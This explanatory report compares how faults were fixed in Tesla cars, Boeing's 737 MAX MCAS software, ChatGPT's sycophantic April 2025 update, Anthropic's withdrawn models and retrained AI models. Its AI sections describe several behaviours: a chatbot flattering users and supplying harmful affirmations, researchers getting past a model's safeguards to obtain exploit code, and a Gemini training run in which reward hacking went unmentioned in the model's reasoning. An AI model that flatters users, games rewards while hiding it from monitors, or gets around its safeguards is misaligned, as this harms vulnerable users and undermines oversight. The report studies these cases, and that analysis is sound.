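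Raw crash counts can also be unfair to Tesla. Its cars report many crashes automatically, while most of its rivals rely on customers to report them, so Tesla may appear in the records more often for the same number of crashes. NHTSA recognised this and examined what happened in each crash, including how long the hazard had been visible and what the driver did, instead of relying on a comparison of totals.

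### Rivals and testing with customers

The evidence that competition explains Tesla's conduct is mixed. NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Its rivals generally chose more cautious names and kept drivers more involved in the steering, so Tesla was not under pressure to match weak checks that they had adopted first. It may still have wanted to stay ahead of them. Its conduct fits the 2003 model by Arora and colleagues, in which the firm with the better product launches early and relies on patches, but it is equally consistent with managers simply believing that their system was safe enough.

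There is better evidence that Tesla relied on customers to find faults. Ordinary owners tried out Full Self-Driving (Beta) on public roads, and NHTSA's Autopilot review attributed 75 crashes, one of them fatal, to its use. The public filings don't show whether anyone at Tesla argued for more testing before release, or whether managers accepted known risks because they could send an update later. Tesla's confidential answers to NHTSA might help, since the agency asked how the company had developed and tested the Autopilot repair.

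The doors are the only case where reporters have described an internal argument. Bloomberg reported that Musk insisted on electric doors even after people inside the company raised safety concerns. A software update could not have replaced the missing handle, so the ability to patch is a poor explanation for that decision.

Competition more clearly affected how widely the design spread. Chinese carmakers widely adopted the concealed handles that Tesla had popularised, while fighting a price war and developing cars in about half the time that older manufacturers take. Eight of them had to recall cars on the same day as Tesla, for the same kind of door release. One was Xiaomi. One of its SU7s had crashed and caught fire in 2025, and Chinese state media reported that passers-by could not open the doors to pull the driver out.

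## Boeing's MCAS software and the fix that came after two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from one sensor. Boeing soon began work on a patch, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, let the MAX keep flying in the meantime. On 10 March 2019, before the patch was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Congress later obtained internal records from both Boeing and the FAA, which show how officials weighed the danger while they waited for the patch.

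### The contest with Airbus

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with engines that burn about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering replacing the 737, a design from the 1960s, with a new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from the Airbus family. Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737, which it could deliver years sooner than a new design, and launched the 737 MAX the following month.

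Airlines' existing 737 pilots could also switch to an updated 737 with little training. Boeing promised that they would need no time in a flight simulator, and agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. After flight tests began in 2016, the FAA approved Boeing's plan for "Level B" training, which pilots can complete on a computer. The trade publication AIN (2020) reports that Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system that would act only in limited conditions, so the FAA focused on other parts of the aircraft. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

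Competition affected both the aircraft's design and what Boeing told pilots about it. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would stop any MCAS malfunction. The published records don't suggest that Boeing knowingly released a dangerous system because it could patch it later.

### How one sensor could push the nose down

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already steep. Accident investigators told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing studied various options, then chose to change the aircraft's shape and add MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. MCAS swivelled the stabiliser, the horizontal part of the tail, to bring the nose down.

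The aircraft had two vanes that measured the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing's slides from November 2018, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) published with the record of a hearing, describe how it worked:

1. If the vane showed too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees a second.
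2. If a pilot moved the stabiliser back with a thumb switch, MCAS stopped and reset.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS acted again if the vane still showed a steep angle.

MCAS took just over nine seconds to move the stabiliser its full 2.5 degrees. If a vane was stuck at a high reading, the cycle kept repeating, and the stabiliser moved further out of position each time the pilot corrected too little. If he reversed only 1.5 degrees each time, it would be three degrees out of position after three cycles. According to the slides, repeated cycles could overpower the control column, so that pulling it back would no longer raise the nose.

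On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times. Neither that crew nor the crew that had flown the same aircraft the previous day knew that MCAS existed. Pilots could stop it for good by using two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, the standard response to a stabiliser that moves on its own (a "runaway stabiliser"). The previous day's crew had met the same fault, used the switches with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

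Gates explains in *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* how Boeing justified relying on one sensor. Pilots in a simulator recovered easily from a single false activation, so Boeing rated the risk in normal flight as "major", a fairly low category that doesn't require a second sensor. The pilots had not faced repeated activations or the burst of other warnings that a failed sensor sets off. Boeing rated the same fault "hazardous" in a sharp high-speed turn, which requires a probability below one in 10 million. It met that limit by multiplying the chance of the fault, one in 100,000, by the chance of being in such a turn, one in 1,000. An international panel of regulators later said that this was not standard industry practice.

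In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS from sharp turns to ordinary low-speed flight and let it move the stabiliser much further, but did not repeat the analysis of multiple failures. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not.

Boeing also had earlier warnings. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumes that pilots react in about four seconds. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation, wrote in a letter to colleagues that an engineer asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false activation and concluded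 that it was no worse than a single false activation.

### From the first crash to the second

Most of the dates below come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes |
| 6 November | Boeing sends airlines a bulletin on false angle-of-attack data |
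| 7 November | The FAA issues an emergency directive with nearly the same instructions |
| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines |
| 15 November | A Boeing safety board classes the fault as a danger to the aircraft |
| 27 November | A Boeing official predicts a fix in about six weeks |
| 3–11 December | FAA engineers calculate the risk, and a review board considers it |
| 17 December | Boeing defends its original safety assessment to the FAA |
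| 30 January 2019 | Boeing proposes written material as the only training for the revised MCAS |
| 1 March | The FAA agrees to evaluate that proposal in simulators on 13 March |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX |

The November directive told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure if the stabiliser moved on its own and any of nine other signs appeared. It did not mention MCAS because the FAA had deleted the name from a draft, thinking it might confuse pilots in an emergency when their manuals didn't include it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, later told Congress that the signs of an MCAS fault differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which made the problem slower to diagnose.

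Boeing named MCAS three days later, after many airlines had asked for information. On 13 November, Boeing and the FAA said they were evaluating whether software or design changes were needed, according to The Business Standard's *Events in Boeing's 737 MAX crisis*. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, later told the House committee's staff that the redesign had started right after the first accident.

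Boeing's safety board first put the fault in a less serious category. On 15 November it decided that the chance of losing an aircraft because the crew responded wrongly was greater than one in a billion flights, which made the fault a safety issue for the whole aircraft. Twelve days later Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software" and expected the fix in "maybe six weeks-ish".

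Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the old software while it worked on the patch. It delivered nearly 150 between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387 and exposed more passengers to the fault.

### How the FAA calculated the risk

The FAA used a standard method that the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains. Its basic formula is:

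fleet risk = expected number of failures × chance that a failure causes a disaster × severity

The FAA applied its risk assessment method to a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for about 30 years. It estimated that without a fix there would be 15.4 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. For passenger aircraft, the method calls for corrective action if the expected number of crashes is above 0.02, and this estimate was 770 times that threshold.

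The FAA assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS misfired. At that rate, 15.4 expected crashes would imply about 1,540 misfires over the life of the fleet. If one pilot in ten failed to respond properly, the same number of misfires would cause 154 crashes.

The next step is to estimate how much risk passengers will face during the "control program", the period when the manufacturer and airlines make the repair. The guideline for that period is at most three expected deaths. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, about seven months later. On its December form, it concluded that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until the changes to MCAS were in place.

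A rough calculation shows how the FAA could reach that conclusion after such an alarming forecast. With deliveries continuing, an average of perhaps 450 aircraft would fly during the seven months. If each of the 4,800 aircraft in the lifetime forecast flies for 30 years, those months account for less than 0.2 per cent of the total flying. These figures assume that the risk is spread evenly, and only the 15.4 comes from the FAA.

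| Pilots who fail to respond | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes in seven months | Expected deaths in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.4 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.4 | 270 |

The first row is close to the guideline, and the FAA's engineers, who had better forecasts of the fleet, judged the risk acceptable. The other rows far exceed the guideline. The decision to keep flying therefore depended heavily on a guess about pilots.

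There was already some evidence against the guess. MCAS was known to have misfired on two flights, one of which had crashed. If only one crew in 100 failed, the chance of losing at least one of the two aircraft was just 2 per cent. Two flights are a tiny sample, and a biased one, because people were counting misfires only because of the crash. But Gates notes that even the crew that survived had not reacted as Boeing's analysis assumed. The FAA may not have known about the test pilot who took ten seconds to respond, since the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that Boeing had shared this.

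The method also made estimates seem more precise than they were. The National Academies found that FAA guidance called for comparing a single best estimate with the threshold, without considering how uncertain that estimate was. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that when he needed a similar figure for a different analysis, the pilots he consulted gave widely varying answers, so he picked an average. The FAA declined to discuss its MAX analysis with the National Academies' panel.

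### The defence of the decision

The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that the agency had believed its emergency directive was enough for the time being (AIAA, *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee*, 2019). Boeing and the FAA both argued that the pilots were part of the system. They said that the pilots had trained for a runaway stabiliser, that the remedy was the same whatever the cause, and that the directive had just reminded the pilots of it.

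This argument has some merit. Aircraft often fly with known faults while airlines work through a repair schedule, and if regulators grounded a fleet for every fault, few aircraft would fly. The Lion Air crew that flew the day before the crash had also shown that the switches worked.

The second crash showed that the instructions were not enough, although American investigators thought the Ethiopian crew should have managed the engines and speed better. The two trained pilots had the directive and took its most important step, which was to cut power to the stabiliser. By then MCAS had moved the stabiliser a long way, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual wheel too hard to turn. The pilots switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

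Dickson's other defence was that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. His written answers weaken that defence, because he wrote that when the FAA issued the directive, it had already decided that the permanent remedy was a design change to address MCAS. The FAA knew enough to require new software a year before the final accident report.

Short of grounding the plane, the FAA could also have required simulator training or stopped deliveries until the patch was ready. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, thinks Boeing should have disabled MCAS immediately. That would have removed the danger of false activation, but Boeing had used MCAS to meet the FAA's handling requirements, so the FAA would have had to approve an exception.

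After the second crash, the FAA waited three days to ground the aircraft, while regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere acted sooner. Some news reports said that FAA managers had overruled engineers who wanted to act earlier. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* describes a later government review, which found instead that officials had wanted more detailed data. Emails from those days support this finding.

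### How much the prospect of a fix mattered

The December form shows that the FAA factored in the expected repair, accepting the risk only until the new software was installed. Bahrami likewise called the redesign "the fundamental issue" and acknowledged that the directive was an interim measure. He answered "Yes, we did" when the committee's staff suggested that he had decided the changes could wait.

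The calculated risk also rose with the expected repair time, so an optimistic forecast made continued flying look safer. If the FAA had used Boeing's estimate of six weeks, the calculated risk would have been about a fifth as high. The FAA used a more cautious estimate of seven months, but the fix took 16 months longer than that.

If no fix had been in sight, the FAA probably could not have let the MAX fly indefinitely with a risk 770 times the threshold for action, but it might have tried stricter training before grounding the aircraft. How the prospect of a patch affected Boeing's thinking is less clear. In January 2019 the company was still telling the FAA that MCAS did not affect flight safety in a way that required more than written training material. That suggests Boeing had too much confidence in the existing aircraft, whether or not it was also counting on the patch.

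### The alert that Boeing left for a later update

The 737 MAX also had a smaller software fault. Every plane was supposed to warn its pilots if its two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed, but the display software made this alert work only on planes with an optional gauge, which most airlines had not bought.

Boeing's engineers discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. In May 2019, the company said it had reviewed the fault internally, found no effect on safety, and decided it was acceptable until the next planned update of the display software. Boeing had scheduled that update for 2020. This is the clearest documented case of Boeing delaying a repair to the MAX because a patch was already planned. The company probably wanted to avoid testing and certifying a separate update for one alert, although it did not discuss cost in its public explanation.

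According to DeFazio and Larsen (2022), Boeing kept delivering aircraft without a working alert and disclosed the problem only after the Lion Air crash. They quote a letter from Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, who conceded that the rules had not required such an alert. But once the alert was part of the approved design, Boeing had to provide it on every aircraft.

The alert could not have stopped MCAS, but it might have helped mechanics find the faulty vane after the earlier Lion Air flight. Indonesia's investigators listed its absence as a contributing factor in the crash. The FAA's emergency directive also named the alert as one of nine signs to look for, "if the option is installed", so pilots on most MAX aircraft were relying on instructions that included a warning their cockpit could not show.

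### Writing the code and proving it safe

On 16 May 2019, 199 days after the first crash, Boeing announced that it had finished the new MCAS software and flown it on 207 test flights. The FAA did not clear the aircraft to return to service until 18 November 2020, 552 days later.

Matt Kiefer, a member of an independent board that reviewed the repair, described the main changes to the U.S. House of Representatives in December 2019:

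- MCAS compares both vanes, and the system switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- The software keeps track of the pilot's own adjustments and returns the stabiliser to that position after MCAS has acted.
- A limit prevents automatic commands from moving the stabiliser so far that pilots lose control.
- The two flight computers check each other's commands, and automatic movement stops if they disagree.

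The new MCAS also acts only once for each steep-angle event. The limit on movement was a late addition that the FAA first discussed publicly in May 2019, according to Satcom Guru's *The Beat Goes On* (2019). The comparison between computers came later, after FAA pilots in a simulator found in June 2019 that a fault in one computer's processor could also drive the stabiliser nose-down. Boeing had to redesign the system to use both computers at once. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists multiple further tests of how the redesigned software behaved during failures.

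The review kept turning up other faults, some of which had nothing to do with MCAS.

| Date | Fault | Type of repair |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Flight computers with the updated software failed to start on a test aircraft | Software |
| February 2020 | Rags, tools and other debris in about half of some 400 undelivered aircraft, including in fuel tanks | Inspection and cleaning |
| March 2020 | Boeing agrees to separate wires that ran too close together and could, in a remote case, cause loss of control | Rewiring |
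| April 2020 | Two more software faults, one of which could cause a runaway stabiliser | Software |
| June 2020 | Damaged shielding on engine panels, which could lead to a loss of power | Inspection and repair |

The January failure had not appeared in simulators, which is a good reason to test a patch on a real aircraft. But flight tests alone can't show that a rare fault is gone. If a serious fault appeared once in every 1,000 flights, Boeing would have had about an 81 per cent chance of completing its 207 flights without seeing it. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be about a million times rarer than that, so engineers have to analyse how each part could fail and check the software's response.

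The final steps also took months. Certification flights lasted three days, ending on 1 July 2020. The FAA then allowed 45 days for public comment on the design changes, and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union spent nine days evaluating the training (FAA, 2021). Pilots now had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

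The long review cost Boeing a great deal of money, but it did not put passengers at risk because the aircraft was grounded. Grounding protected passengers from the fault on the day it took effect, while the patch took 20 more months. If the FAA had grounded the MAX in November 2018, the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight would not have boarded one.

### Costs and legal aftermath

In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it $18.6 billion, including compensation to airlines and the expense of building aircraft it could not deliver. It had dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, the previous month.

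A year later the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about MCAS, but agreed not to prosecute if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and $500 million to the families of the dead. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, which matched the prosecutors' estimate of what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. Boeing estimated that the grounding cost 76 times as much as the penalty.

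Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Six months later Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's claim that the company had misled investors about the aircraft's safety.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, two days before the Justice Department's agreement with Boeing was due to expire. The department later decided Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up adequate safeguards against fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December 2024. In May 2025 the two sides reached a new deal that let Boeing avoid a conviction by paying or investing $1.1 billion. The judge dismissed the case that November at the government's request, although he doubted the deal served the public interest.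 Victims' relatives asked an appeals court to reverse him. The same month, a Chicago jury awarded $28 million to the family of a woman killed on the Ethiopian flight. Boeing had already settled most of the families' civil claims.

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. The law also ordered the National Academies' study of the FAA's risk method. The study's panel found that the agency had only one recognised expert in the method and no regular training in it. The FAA later accepted seven recommendations from the government review that AVweb describes, including one to update its decade-old guidance on assessing risk after an accident.

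The FAA also took over the final safety check of each new MAX in 2019, and returned part of that work to Boeing only in September 2025. Under a law passed in December 2022, Boeing must add a further check on the two angle-of-attack vanes to every MAX, and airlines must install it within three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, the largest version.

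## ChatGPT's withdrawn update and the repair of hosted AI models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI took about five days to release the update, notice the fault and remove the update for every user, while Boeing needed 20 months to get its new MCAS software into service. OpenAI could act this quickly because it hosts ChatGPT, so users had no patch to install. However, the rollback couldn't undo the effects of any advice users had already followed.

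### How the update came to flatter users

ChatGPT at the time ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and had since given five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal responses. The model then answers many prompts, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

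The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. That signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

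Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval instead of better answers.

OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but they could still do harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives a frank answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average, so the frank answer wins as long as the main signal has more than half the weight. If that weight starts at 75 per cent and three changes each cut it by 10 percentage points, any one change leaves it at 65 per cent, and the frank answer still wins. All three together leave it at 45 per cent, and the model learns to flatter. Firefox's developers had a similar problem when branches of the code that had passed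 their own tests caused trouble after a merge.

### What the tests and the user trial measured

OpenAI checked the combined update in four main ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the answers seemed helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's principles | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
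| Safety tests | Mostly the direct harm a malicious user could do, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up and down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the problem for a while, and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

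The user trial counted thumbs up and thumbs down, the same ratings that training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to please raters would therefore do well, and a larger trial with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Facebook's practice of sending an update to 2 per cent of its site first works because crashes are recognisable as faults, whereas flattery registers as user satisfaction.

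The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. Several worried about a change in the model's tone and style, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI then had to decide whether these concerns justified holding back the update when its tests and the user trial looked good. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Neither account explains whether being able to roll back the update influenced that decision. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it made no announcement in advance and gave little detail in its release notes. Managers who could not fix a mistake for months would probably have taken the testers' unease more seriously, but that is an inference from how patching works in general. The company has since promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the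 only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also planned an extra trial phase for some updates, with users who volunteer to give feedback.

### The rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| 25 April | The update reaches all users |
| 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night changes its instructions |
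| 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes around 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second account |

OpenAI took about three of the five days to notice the fault. It still had the previous version, so it didn't have to write a correction, and it spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The change to ChatGPT's instructions on Sunday night reduced much of the harm before the rollback began. Willison (2025), a programmer who had found the company's first account of the incident thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a chatbot's personality.

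Users can tell when a service is down, but they may not suspect a fault when a chatbot praises their bad idea. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them. Someone with a real eating disorder might have made the same request.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update led one in a million of them into a serious mistake, it harmed 500 people in less than a week. Nobody knows the real figure, and it would be hard to find out, because the harm happened in people's lives and wouldn't appear in server error logs.

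### Harm that the rollback did not reach

A rollback changes a model's future answers but does not help a person who has already quit a job, stopped taking a medicine or become more convinced of a delusion because of an earlier one. Carmakers have to write to the owners of recalled cars, but neither of OpenAI's accounts of the incident mentions contacting users who had received dangerous answers.

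A rollback also brings back any faults in the older version. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* cites press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the update made the problem much worse but did not start it. OpenAI described the restored version only as having "more balanced" responses.

The best-known lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's death concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility and has told the court that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The update could not have played a part in his death, and the rollback restored a version of the same model he had been using.

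Many more suits followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general filed their own cases the same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' cases as coordinated and partly identical in wording. Many of their claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta.

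The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died earlier in 2026, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The complaint describes a reduction from 400 milligrams a day to zero. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death.

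The other suits are also allegations, and most concern ChatGPT's general design, age limits or safeguards rather than the April update. In November 2026, families were still in a San Francisco courtroom learning whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

It is also hard to establish cause. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 45,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A death soon after a conversation therefore does not by itself show that the conversation contributed. The text of the conversation is much better evidence, and OpenAI usually has it. But how many deaths ChatGPT contributed to, or how many it prevented, may never be known.

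Some of the alleged harm fell on people other than ChatGPT's users. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Ways to repair a hosted model

The table lists the ways the provider of a hosted model can deal with a fault, from most to least reliable.

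| Method | What the provider does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Users lose everything useful about it too |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | The earlier version's faults return |
| Filter | Uses a separate program to block certain requests or answers | It misses some harmful ones and blocks harmless ones |
| Changed instructions | Adds text that the model receives with every conversation | The model may not follow it |
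| Retraining | Changes the model itself | The effects are hard to predict and check |

Withdrawing a hosted model is certain to stop further harm from it, which a developer can't promise after publishing open weights. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. On 9 June, it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

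Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that evening that they were already offline. By comparison, the FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX after the plane's second crash.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this posed little danger because every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the withdrawal prevented little harm, but Anthropic made this assessment itself while trying to get its product back on sale.

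Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved. By then OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But for the first two weeks, Anthropic's customers could switch to a competitor, and a company considering voluntarily withdrawing a model has to expect that its customers could do so too.

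A company that withdraws a faulty chatbot may also face protests from people who like it. Users can value a chatbot's fault, which is rarely true of a defect such as bad car brakes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

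Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but repeated attempts aren't independent and are likely to attract attention. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days so that it can investigate such attempts, and it believes the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

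The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. If programmers send a million harmless requests a day and the filter wrongly stops 1 per cent of them, it interrupts work 10,000 times a day, perhaps to stop a handful of dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to catch requests that are probably innocent, so that a person who gets slightly past the boundary still gets something fairly safe. This seems a sensible precaution, but it means refusing some legitimate work, and a competitor with a looser filter will look more helpful.

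Changing the system prompt, the text a provider sends to a hosted model along with each conversation, is faster still. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's on the Sunday night, before it began the rollback. Willison (2026) reproduces a notice that Anthropic later used to tell its models about the June suspension, which had happened after their training. Instructions work well for supplying a fact the model lacks, but it is harder to use them to remove a tendency that training has built in, such as flattery. For example, telling models not to take shortcuts makes them do it less often but does not stop them.

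### Why retraining differs from correcting code

When Tesla's rear-camera screen stayed blank, engineers could find the code responsible, change it and check that the picture appeared. No single number in an AI model makes it flatter people, because its behaviour depends on billions of them acting together. Retraining with new examples or rewards adjusts many of those numbers at once, so developers then test the model to find out what they have changed.

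It can be hard to know where to begin repairing a model. Researchers working on Google's Gemini models measured the models' behaviour to find out which stage of training was responsible for it. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* concludes that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, has a large influence and is a good place to intervene. This tells the researchers which stage of training to change, but that is much less precise than knowing which line of code to correct.

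The new training may not cover every situation. A model trained to behave well in ordinary chats can still misbehave on programming tasks. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could weaken as a conversation grew longer. This matters because someone in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. That October it reported that 91 per cent of a retrained model's answers met its standard, up from 77 per cent, in deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is a worthwhile improvement, but the repair is unfinished because 9 per cent of the answers still fell short.

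Retraining can also change behaviour that developers didn't intend to change. OpenAI meant the April update to make ChatGPT more intuitive, but it also made the model flatter users. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests often makes it refuse harmless ones that merely look dangerous, so the Gemini researchers measured both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.

The most worrying possibility is that retraining hides a fault without fixing it. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which the reasoning was accidentally visible to the process that scored the model, so the model could lose points for mentioning a shortcut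 as well as for taking one.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the training by the words in the model's reasoning would have wrongly thought it a success.

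To see how this affects someone who relies on reading the model's reasoning, suppose the model takes 100 shortcuts at first and that number rises by 26 per cent, the same as the signs of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The reader would see slightly fewer shortcuts than before, though the total had gone up and the hidden ones had quadrupled. (The mentions fall by much less than 61 per cent because that figure counts words, and a model can mention a shortcut briefly.)

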